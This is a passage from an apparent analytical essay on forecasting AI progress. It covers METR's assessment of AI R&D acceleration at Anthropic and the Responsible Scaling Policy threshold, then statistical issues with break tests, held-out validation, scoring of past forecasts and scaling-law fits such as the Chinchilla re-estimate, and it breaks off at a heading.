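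Steady capability scores could hide a slowdown in gains from reinforcement learning that is offset by growing gains from pretraining. If METR's hypothesis is right, an index that limited every model to the same small amount of output should show the 2026 break more clearly.

Tests on the indices may also have too little power to detect a change. In the plan described earlier for testing the ECI, a full year of new models gave an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 22 points a year. Less than a year has passed since February 2026, so the ECI's growth could have sped up by several points a year without producing a significant break.

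### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined whether the pace of progress at Anthropic had changed. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

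The main public evidence of a change in pace is a break in October 2025 in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Accounts of the comparison period differ. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the preceding twelve months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025. The period matters because the speed-up is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one.

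Another choice is whether to allow a jump. Anthropic's Mythos models were much stronger than the ones before them, and one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single step up at Mythos and no change of pace around it. A fit with two lines that have to meet can't represent a step, so the step appears as extra slope in the second line. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year throughout, with a one-off jump of 5 points. If the earlier line is well determined and new models arrive evenly over the following year, the second line has a slope of 21.5 points a year. This looks like a 1.5× speed-up, and the false extra slope of 7.5 points a year shrinks only as more time passes.

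Mowshowitz thinks that adding Anthropic's internal models rules out a pure step, meaning a jump with no change in slope. dprkay (2026) agrees in another LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform*, but finds that a jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits the points well. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists how much METR's own estimate changes with the choice of analysis. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports a figure that METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

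| Analysis | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Range over METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× | Lorica |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4× | Lorica |
| Jump allowed at Mythos | 1.63× | dprkay |
| Jump at Mythos, slope changing ten weeks later | 1.69× | dprkay |
| Before the latest internal models | about 1.7× | Mowshowitz |
| With the latest internal models | about 1.9× | Mowshowitz |
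| One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97× | Brinsa |

Every row is above 1, which is decent evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. This evidence is weaker than seven separate findings would be, since most of the rows reuse the same few AECI scores. dprkay also says the pattern might be noise, because the error bars are very large.

### A threshold of twice as fast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold based on how much AI progress has sped up. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses this threshold when two conditions hold. Overall capability must be advancing, or be expected to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's own contribution rather than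 faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but then added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since written in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

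The data can't settle a disagreement between 1.9 and 2. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval as about 1.3× to 3×, and an estimate in the middle of such an interval is nearly as likely to be too low as too high. A threshold therefore needs a rule for handling that uncertainty. If Anthropic had to act whenever the interval included 2, it would have to act now. If it had to act only once the whole interval lay above 2, an equally imprecise estimate would have to reach about 3× first. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, which is meant to prompt action before the evidence is conclusive. The policy as Cotra describes it allows this, because the company only has to "expect" such a pace, but that wording also gives the company more discretion.

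### One speed-up per company

The second condition, about the cause, is harder still. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by splitting the ECI frontier by company. The split attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier tracked whichever company was ahead.

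A pooled frontier can badly misdate such changes, as in this hypothetical example. In month 0, Company A is at 100 points and speeds up from 7 to 14 points a year. Company B starts at 104 points and speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year in month 15.

| Month | Event | Pace of the pooled frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A doubles its pace | 8 points a year |
| 8 | A overtakes B | 14 |
| 15 | B doubles its pace | 14 |
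| 36 | B overtakes A | 16 |

The pooled series has two breaks, in months 8 and 36, but neither company changed its pace in either month. The second break is a speed-up of only 1.14×, although B's pace had doubled. A break test on the pooled frontier could therefore correctly reject a single trend line but give the wrong date and size for the change in pace.

nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break should be anything other than large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first break, because coding agents were not yet good enough. The fall in METR's estimate to 1.4× with other companies' models included is at least consistent with this, since those models would already reflect the earlier speed-up. The argument has the same form as gw's about OpenAI's loss: a company catches up,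 and its own series accelerates while the methods behind the change are not new to the industry.

METR's account is partly consistent with the objection. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the break occurred. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The break and the present pace may therefore have different causes, and no test for the date of a change can separate them. METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and a third favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

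Cotra checks whether AI assistance could be large enough to double the pace of capability growth. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling the pace through methods alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. If research labour and experimental computing power matter equally in finding better methods, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive, which is the square of that speedup. Cotra arrives at about 10 times after allowing for the easiest ideas being used up first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

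The agreement shows that the explanation is possible, but the calculation is based on the assumption that AI caused the whole speed-up, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The company could get better evidence by, for example, randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without the newest models and comparing the results.

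## Holding back later data and scoring old forecasts

Break tests describe how a series behaved in the past, but a forecaster also needs to know how well a curve predicts AI models that were not used to fit it. An analyst can check this immediately by fitting the curve only to earlier models and comparing its predictions with the results of the latest ones. Scoring published forecasts takes longer because the data have to arrive first, but nobody could have fitted the curve to those data.

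### Why the split has to follow the calendar

In many fields, analysts test a model on a random share of the data that they held out when fitting it. In a time series, most of the held-out points fall between points used in the fit, so the test measures interpolation (filling gaps) instead of forecasting. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness.

This illustration uses eight readings in doublings, one per step: 0.1, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8, 4.1, 6.1, 7.9 and 10.0. The first five come from the overfitting example and rise by about 1 per step. After that, the readings rise by about 2 per step.

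Suppose a random split hides the sixth reading, 6.1. Simply averaging its two neighbours gives 6.0, which misses by only 0.1. A forecaster who had only the first five readings and fitted a straight line to them would have predicted 5.0 and missed by 1.1. The random split gives a smaller error because it leaves later readings, which show the faster pace, in the fitting data.

### Expanding-window validation, step by step

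Expanding-window validation repeats the forecaster's position at several past dates.

1. Fit each candidate curve to the first four readings.
2. Predict the later readings and record the errors, sorted by how many steps ahead each prediction was.
3. Add the fifth reading, refit and predict again.
4. Continue until only the last reading is left to predict.
5. For each distance, take the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

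Here are the one-step predictions from a straight line and a quadratic.

| Readings in the fit | Next reading | Line predicts | Quadratic predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 4.1 | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| First 5 | 6.1 | 4.99 | 5.14 |
| First 6 | 7.9 | 6.72 | 7.72 |
| First 7 | 10.0 | 8.54 | 9.96 |

The linear forecasts were more accurate before the pace changed. Afterwards, the quadratic forecasts caught up with the data within two readings, while the linear ones fell further behind. The quadratic looks worse when the errors are grouped by how far ahead each forecast was made.

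| Steps ahead | Number of forecasts | RMSE, line | RMSE, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.64 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 4.78 |

The quadratic has smaller errors at short distances and the line has smaller errors at long ones, where there are hardly any forecasts to judge by. The series is made up of two straight lines, so neither a single line nor a quadratic has the right shape. If the new pace of 2 per step continues, the reading eight steps after the last one will be 26. Fitted to all eight readings, the line predicts 20.3 and the quadratic predicts 35.5. The quadratic, which halved the error one step ahead, would then be too high by 9.5 doublings, a factor of about 700.

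### Eight curves and four measures of capability

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated by comparing eight curves on expanding windows of data, adding one observation after each fit. The curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line whose slope could change once, and five curves that steepen, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

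The paper computed errors at five distances: the next point only, and all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Six months was the primary distance, chosen in advance as a compromise between looking far enough ahead and having enough data.

| Measure | End of the first fitting period | Best predictor at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Separate lines |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Separate lines |
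| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| Index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | Single line |

On the first three measures, the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other line. But several steepening curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. For WeirdML V2, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which it warns leaves little power to detect a break.

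Choosing the primary distance in advance mattered because otherwise Epoch AI could have picked whichever ranking it liked. It prepared each series in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. For two of the four, it calculated errors in two ways. That makes six rankings per measure at each distance, or 120 in all. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

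Epoch AI also checked how easily the winning curve could change. It dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily series, and recalculated the errors. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test", and the 5% is not a false positive rate. Dropping one point shows whether that point decides the ranking, but every trial contains nearly all the same models and the same break. A formal test would have to account for how different the whole history might have been.

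### Three or four independent tests at most

The first fitting period for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) ended 22 months before the study appeared. Epoch AI could make many six-month forecasts in that time, but those 22 months contain only three complete, non-overlapping six-month periods. The time horizon series has four such periods and WeirdML V2 has two.

Forecasts with overlapping windows have correlated errors because many of the same shocks affect them. Suppose quarterly shocks are permanent and independent, and an analyst makes a one-year-ahead forecast each quarter for 20 quarters. Neighbouring forecasts share three of their four quarters. For estimating the average squared error, the 20 forecasts are equivalent to between seven and eight independent ones.

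One event can also decide the whole ranking, as the change of pace did in the eight-reading example. The arrival of reasoning models had much the same effect in Epoch AI's data. Three measures agreed, but they share most of their models and the same break in trend, so they are far from three independent confirmations.

Hindsight can affect an expanding-window test even if no later score enters a fit. Epoch AI drew up its list of candidates in 2026, knowing what had happened. The list included separate lines for reasoning models, which an analyst in January 2024 would have left out because no reasoning models existed yet. Epoch AI also used the 2026 versions of its indices, in which the estimated abilities of early models already reflected later benchmarks and test results. The test's errors are therefore probably smaller than a forecaster's would have been at the time.

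The result also depends on which curves were tested. Epoch AI did not let any of the five steepening curves flatten, and it included no S-curve, so the best-scoring curve may be a poor guide to when growth will slow. A six-month test could hardly have revealed this problem, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost exponential.

### Held-out data wear out

Held-out data give a fair estimate of a curve's error only the first time analysts use them. Each time they change the curve and test it again, the held-out data become more like training data.

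Suppose six methods all have a true error of 10 percentage points, and the error measured for each on a small held-out set varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the six measured errors will average about 6.2 points. An analyst who chooses the method with the lowest measured error and reports that figure as its expected error will, on average, understate the true error by more than a third.

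The remedy is to divide the series into three periods, using the earliest to fit curves, the next to choose among methods and the last for a single final test. With a dozen frontier models, each period contains very few data points. The practical alternative is to publish the chosen curve with its forecasts and test them on models released later.

An analyst can also search over the size of the first fitting window. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that repeating a test with different window sizes is a form of data snooping, and they propose tests that cover a wide range of sizes at once.

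### Is a held-out test always safer?

Economists often find that a variable predicts well within a sample but fails on held-out data, and many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) argues that this conclusion is often wrong.

Their argument starts from the false positive rate. Adding useless variables to a regression always improves its fit, but the threshold for an F-test rises with the number of variables, so the test still gives 5% false positives. The rate goes up when researchers search through many regressions and report the best. Held-out tests don't prevent this, because once researchers have run the expanding-window exercise, they know how every candidate did and can keep trying others before publishing.

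If the thresholds account for the search, both kinds of test have the right false positive rate, so the choice between them depends on power. A held-out test has less power because it fits the curve to only part of the data. In the 12-model example, the standard error of the slope was 0.17 doublings a year. Fitting only the first six models raises it to 0.48, because there are half as many points over less than half the time.

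Inoue and Kilian compared the tests in simulations where the first fit used between 30% and 70% of the data. Without a search over candidate variables, the in-sample tests had more power in every case. With a search over two candidates, expanding-window tests sometimes beat a two-sided in-sample test, but a one-sided in-sample test still did better than all of them. They also cite work by Clark and McCracken on structural breaks. If a variable predicts the outcome in only part of the period, an in-sample test will eventually detect it, while a held-out test may miss it, depending on when the change came.

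The argument applies only partly to AI trends. The proofs assume large samples and series without trends, and they concern whether a predictive relationship exists. Inoue and Kilian treat choosing the better forecasting method as a separate question, because a method that is wrong in some respect can still forecast better. An analyst testing whether the ECI's trend has changed should therefore use all the data, with a threshold that accounts for any search. Held-out error is more relevant for choosing which curve to extend by six months, since that is a forecasting problem.

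### Backtests of benchmark scores

Forecasters have also used held-out data to choose a method for predicting benchmark scores. In an early example, Owen (2024) predicted results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, write that Owen could predict overall performance on the collection but not performance on individual tasks.

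Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in benchmark scores.

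The table gives the RMSE for frontier models in percentage points.

| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

To avoid leaks, Pimpale and colleagues left the benchmark being predicted out of the calculation of PC-1 and used only the models available at each cut-off. But few frontier models remained to predict, and they say the errors are likely to be noisy, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 is no reason to prefer one method. The 8.2 is also probably too low, because it is the best of six.

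The averages also don't show how errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues state that they have little evidence about longer ones. To estimate errors over many years, a forecaster has to look outside AI, to records like Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs.

They then used release date and Elo to make dated forecasts for three benchmarks of AI agents, with intervals from resampling. The forecasts for the first two benchmarks assume a well-optimized agent program around the model.

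| Milestone | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on Cybench (cybersecurity) | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

As of December 2026, none of the three intervals has ended, so none of these forecasts can have proved too optimistic. So far, a forecast could have failed only if a model reached the milestone before the interval began. The RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years long, so a hit would be very little evidence that the method works.

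Anyone who scores these forecasts first has to decide which agent programs count, because the program matters as much as the date. With a simple program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the best public program using the same model solved 62%. For simple programs, Pimpale and colleagues put the 90% milestone in January 2028, almost two years later.

### METR's seven-month doubling

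In March 2025, METR estimated that the best time horizon was doubling about every seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, and that the doubling time since 2024 might be nearer four months. The best model in that analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR later measured its time horizon at 60 minutes on version 1.1 of the task suite. The table extends that 60-minute result at both doubling times. The last measurement is METR's rough figure of one work week, from its November 2026 update, taken here as a 50% time horizon of 40 hours.

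| Best model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Best in November 2026 | 21 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours |

The headline trend was too slow. Even a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of the stated interval, gives only about 13 hours for November 2026, so the outcome fell outside that interval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result had an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, but starting from 106 minutes and doubling every seven months still gives only 14 hours.

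The four-month rate did very well, but it came from only six models, and a reader who prefers it today is choosing with hindsight. A later revision of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had stronger evidence of a departure from the long-run trend, with OpenAI's o3 above it (p = 0.006). Its main result was still the long-run doubling time, now 207 days.

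Kwa and colleagues also ran a held-out test in reverse, leaving out the shortest tasks and fitting a trend to models from 2023 to 2025. This trend agreed with the one since 2019, which supported a steady pace in the past, but the pace changed after publication.

If METR refits the whole period since 2019, it gets a doubling time of about 196 days, well within the original interval. This agreement doesn't count as a successful forecast, because most of the points in the new fit were also in the old one.

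METR's forecast for month-long tasks can't be scored yet, but it looks likely to miss as well. Its 80% interval for when models would reach a time horizon of 167 hours ran from late 2028 to early 2031. Getting from 40 hours to 167 takes about two more doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, the best models would get there in early 2028, before the interval begins. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about 11 months for the date to fall inside the interval.

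METR had said that most of its uncertainty concerned changes in the trend, which the interval left out. The bootstrap worked as designed, so the miss does not discredit it. The miss shows the error in treating an interval for the slope as an interval for future outcomes.

A critic would give the same forecast a poor score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's trend was a forecast of time horizons on benchmarks, but many readers used it to forecast time horizons in companies' own work, and it was far too fast for that purpose.

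### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It gave no forecast interval. It said that developments such as new chips and more parallel training might sustain the trend for several years, but that cost would eventually limit it. It concluded that nobody should be confident the growth would stop soon.

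Three more years at that rate would have meant 10.6 doublings, or growth of about 1,500×. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimated that the largest runs had grown by less than one doubling. According to the post, a run on the trend line in 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

The 100× gap is much smaller than 1,500×, probably because OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was well above the fitted line. Epoch AI later excluded versions of AlphaGo from one of its own fits as outliers. Measuring growth from such a high point makes the slowdown after 2018 look more abrupt than it was.

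Even the outcome was disputed. The 2021 post estimated the compute for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at 2 × 10²³ operations. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have kept the trend roughly on track, and a commenter argued for 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40.

Over a longer period, the extrapolation was clearly wrong. If training compute had grown tenfold each year from AlphaGo Zero, training runs would have exceeded 10³⁰ operations by the start of 2025. The first model above 10²⁶ came out that February. Even from a starting point ten times lower, the extrapolation would have been thousands of times too high. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier language models has risen about 5× a year since 2020, so a forecaster who concluded in 2021 that scaling was over would also have been badly wrong.

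OpenAI stated no range to check the outcome against, and a warning against being confident that a trend will stop is compatible with almost any result.

### Forecasts made for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is easier to score because it gave percentiles. For the best time horizon at the end of the year, the 20th percentile was about 15 hours, the median 24 and the 80th percentile 40. By February, Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If the best models were at about 40 hours in November, they were at the top of the forecast's 60% range with a few weeks left in the year.

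Whether it is just inside or just outside depends on the task suite used to measure it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on version 1.1 of its suite, which replaced version 1.0 two weeks after Cotra made the forecast. Version 1.0 had even fewer long tasks, so neither version could reliably measure nearly the whole range from 15 to 40 hours. The November figure comes from a later revision. To convert between the suites, a scorer would need enough models tested on both. For the previous revision, Costa found seven such models and calculated that detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 31.

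*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted as a best guess that the rapid doubling of 2024 and 2025 would slow during 2026, and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. By November, METR's 50% time horizon showed no sign of this and was doubling about every 3.6 months. One commenter had already seen a return to the slower rate in the 80% time horizon, so the forecast's accuracy could depend on the success rate chosen. The post gave no interval, and its forecast for 2027 cannot be scored yet.

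*hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions that are better suited to checking calibration. In each of five areas, including video and mathematics, the author had named one task that they gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that they gave about a 20% chance. The review dates from August, when successes could already be counted but AI still had time to manage the remaining tasks. Scoring only the predictions that had resolved by then makes progress look faster than the author expected, even if every probability was right.

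### How many scored forecasts would be enough?

Suppose a forecaster's first three 95% intervals all contain the outcome. That record would still occur 5% of the time if the true coverage were only 37%. To rule out coverage below 95% with the same confidence, the forecaster would need 59 hits in a row.

Misses are more informative than hits, but a few misses are still weak evidence. If five independent predictions each have an 80% chance of coming true, at least four will come true 74% of the time. If the real chances were only 50%, that would still happen 19% of the time. It takes about 35 independent forecasts to tell whether 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time or only 60%.

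Published AI forecasts are far from independent. METR's trend, Cotra's percentiles and the forum post about a slowdown all concern the same time horizon series, so the rapid progress of 2026 affected all three. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized sources.

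People also tend to revisit forecasts that were famous or dramatically wrong, which are not a fair sample. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend comparing influential forecasting models with outcomes as evidence accumulates. Forecasters could build a record of resolved forecasts fastest by publishing many short-range forecasts, with intervals, on benchmarks that different organizations run. They could learn from it whether their six-month intervals are wide enough, but they would have to wait at least three years for the first results on three-year intervals.

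## Predicting large training runs from small ones

A developer planning a large training run can predict its results by training a series of small models, fitting a curve that relates their results to training compute, and extending that curve to the compute of the large run. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The large run tests the prediction as soon as it finishes, whereas a forecast that extrapolates a trend over time can't be checked for months or years.

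### A worked prediction

The most widely used scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and others, usually called the Chinchilla study after the model it produced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size. A sets the term's scale, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the loss due to limited data.

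The developer knows N and D for each small run, measures L and estimates the other five numbers. Training takes about 6·N·D operations.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 700 million parameters, the size term is 482.01/(7 × 10⁸)^0.3478, or 0.404. The table applies the same equation to two larger models, each trained with 100 times the compute of the one before.

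| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion | 0.404 | 0.405 | 2.627 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The last row shows a model the size of Chinchilla. Irreducible loss makes up 92% of its total loss, so a forecast can have a very small percentage error and still be poor. On this curve, lowering the largest model's loss by 1% would take about twice as much compute.

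### What the developer controls

A developer who fits a scaling law to small training runs has better data than an analyst who fits a trend to a dozen frontier models released over several years. The analyst didn't choose the models, can't repeat the process that produced them, and can't treat them as independent, because each builds on the last. The developer can spread the runs over a wide range of sizes, which makes the estimated slope more precise, and can repeat a run with a different random seed to measure the scatter directly. Every run starts from scratch, so a lucky result doesn't carry over to the next one. The developer can also keep the largest of the small runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts it.

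Small runs also take little compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), if data grow in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

The main remaining assumption is that the large run uses the same training recipe as the small ones, meaning the same architecture, data mix and training method. Settings that must change with size, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), have to follow a rule chosen beforehand. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that changing the data or the optimization can alter the curve itself. A law fitted to one recipe therefore can't predict the effect of better recipes, including any that contributed to the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

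The power law also has to hold beyond the range of the small runs, and the large run has to avoid problems that only appear at scale, such as unstable training or a shortage of fresh text.

The small runs also have to be well tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They saw no law with 4 combinations and couldn't estimate one reliably with 16. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

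Small models need this much tuning because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little will therefore tend to overstate loss most for the smallest models, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large run too optimistic.

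### Rebuilding the Chinchilla data from a chart

Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance between parameters and data in three ways. One of these, fitting the equation above, gave a different answer from the other two. The group hadn't released its data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a chart in the paper. They converted the chart to a format that lists every point's position and colour, then read the model size and compute from the position and the loss from the colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five outliers, whose models were trained on very little data for their size.

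| | Hoffmann's estimate | Re-estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

B changed most, but its standard error is so large that the change isn't statistically significant. The error is large because, over the range of the data, a larger B combined with a larger β gives almost the same losses. The changes in E and β are highly significant.

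Both fits predict a loss of 2.63 for the 700-million-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the original fit predicts 1.921 and the re-estimated fit predicts 1.974. Under the re-estimated fit, lowering the loss from 1.974 to 1.921 would take about ten times as much compute. The original fit also implies training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-estimated fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group used for Chinchilla.

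The original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Hoffmann's group reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent a = β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing the wider interval to the original width would take 2,500 times as many runs, about 600,000 in all.

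One of the original study's lead authors later explained that the group's software had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look so small that the search for the best fit stopped early. The same thing happened in every bootstrap resample, so the estimates all stayed close to their starting values, and the resulting intervals were too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty.

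The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the Chinchilla study's analysis in several ways and found that its main advice, to increase parameters and data at the same rate, still held.

### How much the fitting choices matter

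That advice overturned a 2020 result by Jared Kaplan and others, who had concluded that data should grow more slowly than model size N, in proportion to N^0.74. For a model 100 times as large, this means about 30 times as much data instead of 100 times. Later work traced most of the disagreement to details such as the learning rate schedule and which parameters to count.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys 51 papers on scaling. Forty-five gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 shared their scores or trained models. Most of the papers that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50. A majority of the papers reported no meaningful check of the law.

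Li and colleagues then refitted scaling laws to three datasets, changing one choice at a time. Some results depended heavily on which runs they included. When they used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio for large models was below 18, and when they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A developer who trains only models near the ratio they believe is best may therefore get a fit that seems to confirm that belief.

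The starting point of the search also mattered. On the rebuilt Chinchilla data, a search that started from Hoffmann's published numbers returned almost the same numbers, although a wider search found a better fit. Changing the measure of error made less difference than most other choices but still produced a wide range of recommended model sizes.

### Equally good fits that disagree

Very different curves can fit the same runs, so even perfect reporting wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla equation separately to four published sets of runs in the standard way. They then searched for other values of the equation's five parameters that fitted at least as well, and extended the most extreme curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between those curves by a factor of 14 to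 146, depending on the dataset.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on simulated data, where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove how close each curve was to the best fit, two curves within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75. These factors describe the extremes and have no probability attached, so they aren't confidence intervals. They also leave out random variation between training runs, which would widen the range.

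Much of the difficulty in extrapolating comes from the irreducible loss, E, which is hard to estimate because small runs have losses far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed at sizes near those tested, but their estimates of E varied greatly. This affected a comparison between two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. The design that did worse in the tests would overtake the other at larger sizes if each had its own E, but never if both shared one. The researchers preferred the design that did better near the tested sizes, where the laws are most reliable.

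### Predictions made before the result

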